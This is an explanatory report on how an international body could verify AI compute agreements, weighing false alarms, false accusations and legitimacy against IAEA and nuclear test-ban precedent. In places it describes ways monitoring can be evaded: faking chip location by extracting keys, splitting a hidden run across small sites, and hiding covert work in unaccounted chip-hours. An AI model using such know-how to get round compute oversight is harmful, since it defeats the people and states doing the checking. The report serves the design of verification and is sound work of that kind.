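# International AI monitoring bodies: legitimacy, false accusations and trust in verification

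## What an AI monitoring body would do and why its legitimacy matters

An international AI monitoring body would check whether states keep an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI). None exists yet, but governments have built similar bodies for nuclear material, chemical weapons and nuclear tests, and many proposals for AI borrow from them. Inspectors would visit data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, and compare what they find with what the government has reported.

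States want such checks because each fears the other will cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Without a way to check compliance, two states may be unable to make a deal that both want. The paper defines verification broadly as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. The state that has to show that it is complying is the Prover and the state that examines the evidence is the Verifier, though under some agreements every state is both.

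An AI monitoring body can fail by missing a real violation or by helping to condemn a state that complied. Writers on AI verification tend to focus on missed violations. For example, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe verification mechanisms as tools that give confidence "typically by detecting violations". But a government deciding whether to sign also has reason to fear wrongful accusation, because it would be opening its data centres to people whose mistakes it might suffer for.

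### From declaration to response

Suppose a group of states agree to declare all their training runs above a set amount of compute. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Scher and Thiergart analyze a similar rule, a ban on runs above the threshold. They chose it partly because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the risk from the resulting model, and partly because a rule about safety itself is hard to discuss while the science of AI safety is so undeveloped. Under either rule, inspectors must establish that nobody has hidden a large run.

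The process starts with a declaration, in which the government lists its AI chips, the sites that hold them and the large training runs that its companies and agencies carry out. Honest mistakes are easy to make. A ministry can overlook chips that a company bought second-hand, or it can read the rule differently from its neighbours. If a company trains a model in March and trains it further in June, for example, counting this as one run or two can decide whether it crosses the threshold for declaration. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, says that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight. Inspectors therefore have to visit the sites and check the declaration.

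An AI monitoring body would collect monitoring signals, such as the location of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech and a high-tech way to track them. In the low-tech version, inspectors visit, count the chips, and leave cameras behind to check that the declared chips stay in place. In the high-tech version, chips report their approximate location by responding to servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. This works only while the private key inside the chip stays secret, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

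Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre can keep a register of its jobs, and the monitoring body can check the register by re-running some of the jobs in a facility that both sides trust, or by comparing it with outside measurements such as power consumption. The body can also cap the data flowing in and out of a group of chips so that they can still answer users' queries but cannot usefully join a training run spread over many sites. Any anomaly is a signal of a possible violation, though some will have innocent causes. Examples include a chip missing from its rack, a camera that went dark, and a building that draws more power than its declared chips need.

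Analysts then have to work out what the signals mean. In the method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, they subtract the chip-hours whose use inspectors can confirm from the total available at a site, then check whether the remainder is enough for a training run above the threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a chip that could perform 10^15 operations a second runs at 40% of that in practice. The chip performs 0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a run at the threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 20,000 such chips has 20,000 × 8,760, or about 175 million, chip-hours in a year. If inspectors can confirm what 110 million of them were used for, the remaining 65 million are too few for a run above the threshold, but if they can confirm only 100 million, the remaining 75 million are enough.

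The only difference between the two cases may be how well somebody kept the site's records. A gap of 75 million chip-hours is an ambiguous finding because it shows that a violation was possible but not whether one happened. A compliant state cannot quickly clear itself, because it would have to prove that something did not occur. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetric burden of proof among the basic challenges of the field. Distributed training makes the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to add up the unexplained hours across a whole country. Many small bookkeeping lapses can then raise suspicion of one large violation.

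An official finding turns the analysts' assessment into the position of the whole body: the state complied, it did not, or the evidence is inconclusive. It is an open question who should have the power to make such findings under an AI agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves to future work what powers an international institution should have, how it should make its core decisions, how nations should share power within it and how it should handle possible violations. Errors at this step can be political. The analysts may write "possible, with these caveats", and a board of governments may drop the caveats or vote according to its members' alliances.

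The last step is the response, in which states may demand an explanation, impose sanctions, leave the agreement, or quietly start a large training run of their own. The AI literature is thin here too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms, ends its analysis at the detection of a violation and offers nothing specific about what should follow. Even when the finding is right, a response can be wrong if it is out of proportion to the breach. A response can also come too early. A government with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services (its "national technical means") can make a public accusation based on a signal that only it has seen, bypassing everyone whose job was to check it.

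### Alarms, findings and accusations

Several things can go wrong between declaration and response, and it helps to name them separately. A false alarm is a signal that points to a violation when there is none. For example, a camera fails and the register has a gap, so an analyst telephones the operator, who explains, and the matter ends there. A sensitive system will produce many false alarms, but they do little damage as long as everyone expects them.

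A false finding is an official conclusion of non-compliance that is wrong. In the example above, the board would make one if it wrongly concluded from the 75 million unexplained chip-hours that the state had concealed a run. It would be a false finding even if no government ever raised it in public. A false accusation is a claim by a state or an official that a compliant party broke the rules. It may be based on a false finding, an uninvestigated false alarm, or no evidence.

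An accuser can be honestly mistaken or act in bad faith. Better instruments and a second look at the data help against honest error, but they do much less against a government that knows the charge is weak and still wants sanctions or an excuse to leave the agreement. Bad faith can also begin well before the accusation. For instance, a state might give the inspectors a falsified tip and wait for a body with a good reputation to announce the result, even though every official at that body may have acted honestly.

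Outsiders will find it hard to tell a false accusation from a true one. The accused state's defence is also hard to judge, because innocent and guilty states will both deny the charge and complain about the procedure, and both may refuse a further inspection on grounds of military secrecy.

### Legitimacy as a right and as a belief

When outsiders cannot judge the evidence themselves, they judge the legitimacy of the body that produced it. Calling a body legitimate can be a judgement that it has the right to have its decisions accepted, or a report that the governments and people affected believe it has this right. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane drew this distinction in a 2006 article on global governance institutions. In their 2019 work on international organisations, Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn focus on the belief, which researchers can observe without first deciding whether it is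 justified.

An international body's legitimacy traditionally comes from the consent of states. A state that accepted inspections when it signed the agreement has less ground to reject an unwelcome result. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that state consent alone is enough, since many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little choice about what they sign. The same concern applies to AI, where a few countries would write rules that apply to many others.

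Fair procedure is another source of legitimacy. In the running case, it would require that the accused state see the evidence and have time to answer it. The same threshold and tolerance for missing hours would have to apply to friends and rivals, and the people who judge could have no stake in the outcome. The last source is performance, meaning a record of getting things right, which includes clearing the innocent as well as catching cheats. A new AI body would have no record, and even after ten years its record might be hard to interpret, because a decade without findings of cheating could mean either that everyone complied or that the inspectors missed every violation. Its legitimacy would therefore depend mostly on consent and procedure for a long time.

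A monitoring body may have the right to issue findings without being believed to have it, or the reverse. A scrupulous body may be disbelieved because the accused government controls what its public hears, and a biased one may win deference because its findings suit the powerful. Belief matters because a monitoring body has no police, so its findings have force only if governments act on them. Correct findings change nothing if nobody believes the body, but a false finding does far more harm to the state it names if everybody does.

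### Who inspects

Almost all work on international AI monitoring uses three existing organisations as models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it combines accounts of declared material with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions, although its treaty has not entered into force.

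Existing international verification bodies are small for what they do. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, the OPCW has around 100 inspectors, and the CTBTO's network has 337 facilities.

The article came out of a research sprint in April 2026 at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which keeps a database of arms control agreements. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and sorts them by who does the inspecting. In the party-on-party model, states inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate, while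 Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the agreement-established model, the treaty creates its own organisation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention created the OPCW. In the delegated model, the treaty uses the inspectors of an existing organisation, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with the IAEA.

Whether a treaty uses party-on-party or institutional inspectors is closely tied to its number of parties. Bilateral treaties use party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time, while multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this is because two parties can manage mutual inspections but hundreds cannot, and because a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They conclude that there is strong precedent for using institutional inspectors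 in a multilateral AI treaty.

The contrast supports that claim better than the 47.4% figure does, since 47.4% is less than half. The data show what negotiators chose, but not whether institutional inspectors made fewer mistakes or whether accused states believed them more, so the political reason is plausible but not established. The two states that matter most for AI are the United States and China, and if they made an agreement between themselves, the precedent would instead favor each side being inspected by the other's employees. An accused state can most easily dismiss an honest finding under that arrangement, because the inspectors work for the potential accuser.

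National technical means follow a similar pattern. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and sensors, and all seven that forbid concealment, are in bilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as party-on-party inspectors do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their design for AI on these findings. A new organisation would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

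They would also have an anomaly in the compute data trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have historically not requested such inspections when the suspect had a great power as its patron. With an automatic trigger, no one would have to take the political step of making an accusation. But no one would be able to review the anomaly and dismiss it before an inspection either, so the number of compliant states inspected at short notice would depend on how well the trigger was set.

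The analogy with older treaties has several weak points that bear on honest error. INF inspectors had to distinguish two missiles that looked the same from outside but had different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that such nuclear checks rest on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. A compute threshold avoids part of this difficulty because operations can be counted, but a rule about dangerous capabilities would not, since the same chips can be used to train medical models and cyberweapons.

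Andersson Sundén and colleagues put salaries for IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies. AI also changes so fast that the inspection rules would need constant revision. Underpaid inspectors working with outdated rules would misread evidence more often, leading to both false accusations and missed violations.

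### Where AI stands in late 2026

No international body inspects AI on behalf of states, and no treaty provides for one. Existing audits target companies. The UN brief mentions oversight bodies in the European Union, the United States and China that check whether developers meet safety standards. In September 2026, six large American companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

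Proposals for something stronger vary widely in what they would require of states. The more ambitious ones include the inspectorate from the Uppsala sprint and a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) to halt the development of superintelligence, with verification as a key part. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a more modest proposal in an open letter described by Report.az. They called for a body that would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious security incidents.

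In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of a December essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Robert Trager of Oxford sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI (Trager, 2026). The essay proposes an international standards organisation that would not put international inspectors in companies. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already suggested that such an organisation certify whole jurisdictions. The model is the Financial Action Task Force, which puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on grey and black lists. Banks then stop doing business there, according to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the new essay. Even without inspectors, the standards organisation would still judge states, and a country it wrongly refused to certify would lose trade in AI technology.

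*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, is the most direct treatment of verification between the two leading AI powers. It draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. In the running case, for example, "develop AI safely" becomes "declare every run above 10^26 operations". The paper describes three approaches to verification (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based) and treats them as complementary. For the compute threshold, these might be auditors who examine the register, cryptographic evidence that the register is true, and monitoring devices built into the data centre.

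That combination would matter for wrongful accusations, since a state accused because of an auditor's mistake could point to evidence of another kind. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements still need research, testing and talks with the authorities and companies concerned. They also stress research that both countries can trust. This is an early form of the legitimacy problem, since either country would have reason to reject readings from an instrument that only the other had built.

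How soon any of this could work depends on the agreement. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verifiably pool resources for a shared project today. They think rules on what data centres compute, which include the running case, would become verifiable only after about five years of serious effort. Export controls could provide some of the groundwork. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, which the United States could have in place in about a year. They note that the same checks could later help monitor international agreements. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

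The talks have a narrower agenda. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Trump also said there that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

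The leaders met again in Shenzhen later that month. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Without a written agreement, a monitoring body has no terms to check, and either side could later accuse the other of breaking a promise whose wording was never recorded. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

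The incident channel is the most relevant to the risk of being wrongly accused, and the two governments already trade accusations over AI. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A direct line would let the accused government answer at once, but it would not give the other side a way to check the answer. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the line was not in operation as of mid-November, and the two governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

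## How AI monitoring can flag a compliant state

A monitoring body has to decide how strong a signal must be to raise an alarm. A low threshold catches more violations but also flags more compliant states. In the running case, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, and inspectors look for unexplained hours. No operator keeps perfect records, so suppose the unexplained hours at compliant sites differ from the expected number by an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 23 million. A hidden run adds 69 million hours, or three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold determines the rates of false alarms and missed violations as follows.

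| Excess unexplained chip-hours that trigger an alarm | Honest sites flagged | Hidden runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 16% | 2.3% |
| 34.5 million | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 46 million | 2.3% | 16% |
| 69 million | 0.13% | 50% |

A government that mainly fears cheating by its rival will prefer the first row, and one that mainly fears a wrongful accusation will prefer the last. Inspectors need better measurements to reduce both false alarms and missed violations at once. If better records halved the standard deviation to 11.5 million, an alarm set at 34.5 million would flag 0.13% of honest sites and miss 0.13% of hidden runs.

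### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of violations and flags 5% of compliant cases. It is tempting to conclude that any given alarm is 95% likely to be right, but the answer also depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which a violation is really taking place. If the base rate is 1%, then 10,000 inspections include 100 violations, of which the monitor catches 95, and 9,900 compliant cases, of which it flags 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, come from a real violation. For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the general formula is:

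P(violation given an alarm) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a second monitor, with the same error rates, checks the 590 flagged cases. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it will flag about 90 of the 95 violations and 25 of the 495 compliant cases. The probability of a violation after two alarms is then 90 in 115, or about 78%. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by d/f, which is 19 here, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99 after the first alarm and 361:99 after the second. A third independent alarm would bring the probability to about 99%.

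Correlated errors reduce or eliminate this gain. Two power meters with the same calibration fault will both read high, and two analysts who work from the same incomplete register will find the same gap. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, it flags about 248 compliant cases instead of 25, and the probability of a violation after two alarms is 27%. If it repeats all of them, the second alarm adds no evidence of a violation.

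The IAEA's safeguards glossary makes a related distinction between random and systematic error. Repeating a measurement averages out random errors but does not reduce a systematic error, which stays the same throughout the series. If seismologists misjudge the rock under a nuclear test site, for example, the same error affects every test they measure there. Inspectors can estimate a systematic error by measuring something whose true value they know. An AI monitoring body could similarly ask the operator to run a job of known size.

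Evidence of different kinds is less likely to share errors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance, ranging from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. But several of them compare evidence with what the operator declared. If a ministry accidentally omits a cluster of chips from what it declares, evidence from the chips, the network sensors and the staff may all contradict the declaration. Three independent methods would then correctly show that the declaration is false, but a hostile reader could take their agreement as proof of a hidden training run when there was none.

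Nobody knows the base rate at which states would break an AI treaty, so two governments can apply the formula correctly to the same alarm and reach different conclusions. With the monitor above, a government that expects its rival to cheat 30% of the time should conclude from a single alarm that a violation is 89% likely, while one that expects cheating 1% of the time should conclude that it is 16% likely.

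### One GPU monitored for 23 hours

Error rates of 5% make the arithmetic easy, but a real instrument's error rates have to be measured. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured them on one Nvidia H200, a graphics processing unit (GPU), which is the kind of chip on which most AI models run. A sensor clamped around the GPU's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current. The operator's software cannot alter such a sensor, and the sensor does not read the operator's data.

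In this experiment, the operator declares that the GPU runs a small language model. The model reads prompts and generates replies, and the GPU sits idle between jobs. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of these permitted activities, so it needed no examples of prohibited work. The detector splits the current into five-second windows, calculates 25 features of each, and scores each window by how different it looks from the permitted work.

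Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of permitted work would exceed it. On the day of the test, the detector raised false alarms at much lower rates, flagging 0.6% of windows in which the GPU was generating replies and 0.1% of idle windows. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training. The idle recordings had made the threshold higher than necessary. The detector flagged 9% of idle windows from the day that Kimpson used to set the threshold, but only 0.1% from the day before.

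A false-alarm rate of 0.6% is still high, because at 720 windows an hour it means about four false flags an hour on a single busy GPU. Kimpson therefore had the detector score a new, overlapping window every second and the monitor raise an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. Under this rule, the monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

If the rate of one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours held at scale, a data centre with 10,000 such GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or 27,000 a day, far more than an inspectorate the size of the OPCW's could follow up.

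That number is uncertain because it comes mostly from idle time, which made up 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and produced the only alarm. The GPU spent less than half an hour generating replies and triggered no alarms in that time. Kimpson calculates that this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour. For 10,000 busy GPUs, that would be as many as 63,000 false alarms an hour, though the true number could also be close to zero.

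The alarm rule also affects the number of false alarms, but less than one might expect. If each idle window had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, three out of five would be flagged about once in 100 million tries. With a new try every second, an idle GPU would set off a false alarm about once in 28,000 hours. Kimpson saw one in 8.35 hours. One alarm is limited evidence, but the gap is so large that the flags can hardly be independent. Consecutive windows share four of their five seconds, so whatever disturbs one is likely to disturb the next. Kimpson tried rules from two out of three windows to five out of five, and none produced more than two false alarms on replies or four on idle time. Every rule caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training in the test.

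Judging the GPUs together could help much more. A run of 69 million chip-hours takes 10,000 chips over nine months, so a monitoring body looking for such runs can ignore a single GPU that looks suspicious for a minute and raise an alarm only when at least 100 look suspicious at the same time. If each false alarm lasts a minute and the false alarms are independent, 1,100 an hour means that on average fewer than 20 GPUs are in alarm at any moment, and 100 at once would practically never happen.

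But false alarms from GPUs in a data centre are not independent, because the GPUs run the same software and often start work together. Kimpson recorded the GPU generating replies on five occasions, and each time the detector flagged only the first window. If 10,000 GPUs started a job in the same second, the detector might flag them all at once. An alarm rule that ignored brief disturbances would deal with this case, but not with a software update that permanently changed how every GPU draws current. Pooling removes the many small false alarms but leaves a few large ones, which look much more like a real violation.

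These results come from one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson did not test whether one sensor can monitor several GPUs, or how the method performs when an operator serves many different models.

### When the record of permitted work is incomplete

The detector depends on its recordings of permitted work. Kimpson describes a case in which a compliant operator declares all three activities but the inspectors record only the generation of replies. When Kimpson tested a monitor with this incomplete record, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. It also flagged every window in which the model was reading prompts. Reading prompts strains a GPU's arithmetic units and generating replies strains its memory, so the two produce different currents even though both are part of answering a user.

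An impartial analyst would soon distrust a monitor that alarms constantly, but a hostile government with access to the raw data might describe the alarms as evidence of continuous violations. The inspectors could try to stop the alarms by raising the monitor's threshold until idle time no longer triggers it. When Kimpson did this without adding idle time to the detector's training recordings, the false alarms stopped, but the monitor missed all 188 episodes of undeclared training.

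Recordings also go out of date. In a smaller check, Kimpson fitted a detector to a few minutes of reply generation from a single day. It flagged 11% of the rest of that recording and 29% of the same activity on other days. Kimpson recommends spreading the recordings over several sessions. An AI company that changes its models and software every few weeks would need inspectors to return just as often and would have to tell them about each change in advance.

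Even a correct alarm from this monitor shows only that the GPU did something the operator had not declared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared computations that had nothing to do with AI. Suppose a university borrows part of a data centre for a weather simulation and nobody updates the declaration. The state would have broken its duty to declare without training a secret model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation.

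An alternative is to train a detector on labelled examples of training and other work to flag training specifically, but this can also produce false alarms. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of such a detector from recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The ordinary version mistook 2.4% of the windows of prompt reading for training. The other version, which had also learned from examples of operators trying to evade detection, mistook 100% of them. The extra examples helped it catch training that the ordinary version missed, but an honest operator would have set off the alarm whenever a user sent a prompt.

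### Compute accounting and the honest operator

Compute accounting, in which inspectors subtract confirmed chip-hours from the total, can produce a false alarm even if every sensor works. Inspectors can confirm how many operations a declared job required, but to convert operations into chip-hours they need the chips' utilisation, which is the share of theoretical speed the chips reach in practice. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the programming.

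Inspectors who worry about cheating will assume high utilisation, because if they assumed low utilisation, an operator with better software could finish its declared jobs early and secretly use the remaining hours. But Baker and colleagues warn that an honest operator may be less efficient than the inspectors assume and then be unable to account for its chips.

If all 20,000 chips at the site in the earlier example work on declared jobs all year at 40% utilisation, the operator has used all 175 million chip-hours honestly. Inspectors who assume 60% utilisation will calculate that the declared jobs needed only 117 million chip-hours, leaving 58 million unexplained. They will also calculate that a hidden run of 10^26 operations needs 46 million chip-hours, although at 40% utilisation it would need 69 million. The unexplained time therefore seems to be enough for a hidden run. Inspectors who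 assumed 50% would find 35 million unexplained chip-hours, calculate that a hidden run needs 56 million, and clear the operator.

An operator can have good reasons for low utilisation. For example, it may accept lower total output to answer each user faster. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate what utilisation is achievable in practice, instead of choosing a very high figure, and help the operator reach it. They acknowledge that this help would amount to technology transfer, but expect the gains to be limited because training runs commonly reach about 50% already. It is hard to imagine the United States, which restricts China's access to advanced chips, sending engineers to make Chinese data centres more efficient. Without such help, the less efficient country would face more suspicion for the same behaviour.

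Inspectors could try to avoid the assumption by estimating the number of operations from the chips' electricity use, but the energy used per operation depends heavily on the type of arithmetic and the numbers involved. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that it varied about 25-fold on a single Nvidia A100, an older GPU. Inspectors can therefore learn little from power draw alone about how much computing a chip has done.

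Recomputation adds another gap. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because this is faster than fetching the stored result from memory. Suppose they perform 130 operations for every 100 the model requires. Inspectors who count only the required 100 will find 30 with no declared purpose. An agreement could prohibit recomputation, but Baker and colleagues say this would make training substantially less efficient. Their remaining option is to match each chip's physical signals with the signals expected from its declared job. This resembles Kimpson's method and has the same problem with incomplete records.

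### When the same computation gives a different answer

When inspectors re-run part of a declared job, their results may differ from an honest operator's because computers round numbers, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits but perform vast numbers of additions, often in whatever order is fastest at the time. A language model produces its reply piece by piece, and each piece influences the next, so a tiny difference that changes one word can change everything after it.

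Baker and colleagues list other causes of mismatches. Some programs use random numbers on purpose. Some models divide their work among specialised parts, and a request may go to a different part if the first is busy, so the reply can depend on other users' requests at that moment. Two brands of chip may round numbers differently. Faulty hardware matters much less. The studies they cite found between one and thirty memory errors per billion hours of operation, which would be fewer than three a year for 10,000 GPUs.

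These problems have known solutions when the model is only answering queries. The operator can record the random numbers and how requests were grouped, and can use whole-number arithmetic to avoid most rounding. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that many systems already give results identical to the last bit when the hardware, the low-level software and the number of requests in each group stay the same. They also note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released software that removes the dependence on group size, apparently with little loss of speed.

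Inspectors may have to tolerate some variation when they check training. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which hardware randomness was small compared with the signs of non-compliance, which suggests that a tolerance could work. It would have to be loose enough to avoid flagging honest operators but tight enough to catch dishonest ones.

An honest operator can fail to meet the requirements for repeating a job exactly. The inspectors need identical hardware, or software that imitates it, and complete records of how the operator ran the job. If a Chinese company uses Chinese chips and the inspectors have only American ones, or if a technician deletes a log of how the system grouped requests, the results may not match. The operator would then have to explain a difference that it cannot reproduce.

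A mismatch could come from an attempt to cheat, a stray cosmic ray that flips a bit, or a mistake in the inspectors' software, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. Cankaya expects the agreement to collapse quickly if inspectors treat every bug as a deliberate violation, but if they accept every excuse, cheats will blame malfunctions. Cankaya therefore wants tests that identify the typical false alarms and their causes before anyone relies on the system, and an agreed procedure for investigating any other mismatches.

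### The false-alarm rate in nuclear accounting

The IAEA has long dealt with a similar problem in plants that process nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas. Inspectors there compare the amount that the books show with the amount that the operator measures. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − final inventory

For items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. For loose material, the IAEA expects a difference even at an honest plant, because every measurement has some error and material behaves unpredictably during processing. AI monitoring involves both kinds of accounting. Chips can be counted, so a missing chip needs an explanation. Chip-hours are more like loose material, and some will always be unaccounted for, even in a compliant state.

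The IAEA estimates the standard deviation of the MUF from the known errors of the scales and other instruments. It then tests whether the MUF lies more than two or three standard deviations from zero. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms. According to the glossary, the false-alarm probability is generally kept small, for example 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors have to investigate. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) traces the numerical goals to 1977, when an advisory group proposed values for four quantities, including the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. The group meant them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

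At a large plant, keeping false alarms rare makes it hard to detect a real loss. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's expected measurement uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing is 1%, which is 80 kilograms here. If inspectors check the accounts once a year and accept a 1% chance of a false alarm, they will raise an alarm when the accounts show more than about 186 kilograms missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a possible bomb. If someone took that much, the probability of an alarm would rise from 1% to only 1.3%, so inspectors cannot rely on accounting alone.

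The IAEA's 1% false alarm rate and Kimpson's 0.6% apply to very different numbers of tests. If the IAEA tested 100 plants once a year, it would expect one false alarm a year. Kimpson's detector tests each GPU every few seconds, so at 0.6% it would falsely flag about 43,000 windows an hour across 10,000 busy GPUs. To have only one false alarm a year on that many GPUs without pooling, the monitor would need a false alarm rate about ten million times lower than in the experiment. An AI agreement would therefore need to limit the number of false alarms per country per year, not just the rate per test.

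The IAEA's calculation also covers only measurement error. Its glossary excludes mistakes, such as miscopied numbers, from the error estimates used in the test. The IAEA knows from decades of weighing and sampling how large measurement errors usually are. Nobody has comparable data on how often AI companies lose logs, misread a reporting rule or forget to declare a job. A 1% false-alarm rate that left out such mistakes would understate how often an honest state comes under suspicion.

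## Mistaken accusations about nuclear tests

Governments have already made accusations based on errors of this kind in disputes over nuclear testing. A state that suspects a secret underground test often has to rely on seismic waves that travel through rock it has never examined, and its instruments also pick up earthquakes.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. An essay on AI verification in War on the Rocks, an American site on military strategy, says both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The judgement was political since every inspection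 reassured one side but also let it spy on the other.

If 100 ambiguous tremors had occurred on Soviet territory each year, three inspections would have left 97 unexplained and seven would have left 93. Either way, the US government could have called many tremors suspicious if it wanted to. The two governments failed to agree on the number of inspections or settle their other differences, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. According to the essay, a similar problem is likely with AI, because closer monitoring may expose more secrets, while domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more monitoring.

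### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Seismic stations around the world could detect an explosion that large, but it was difficult to determine whether its yield was 150 kilotons or 200.

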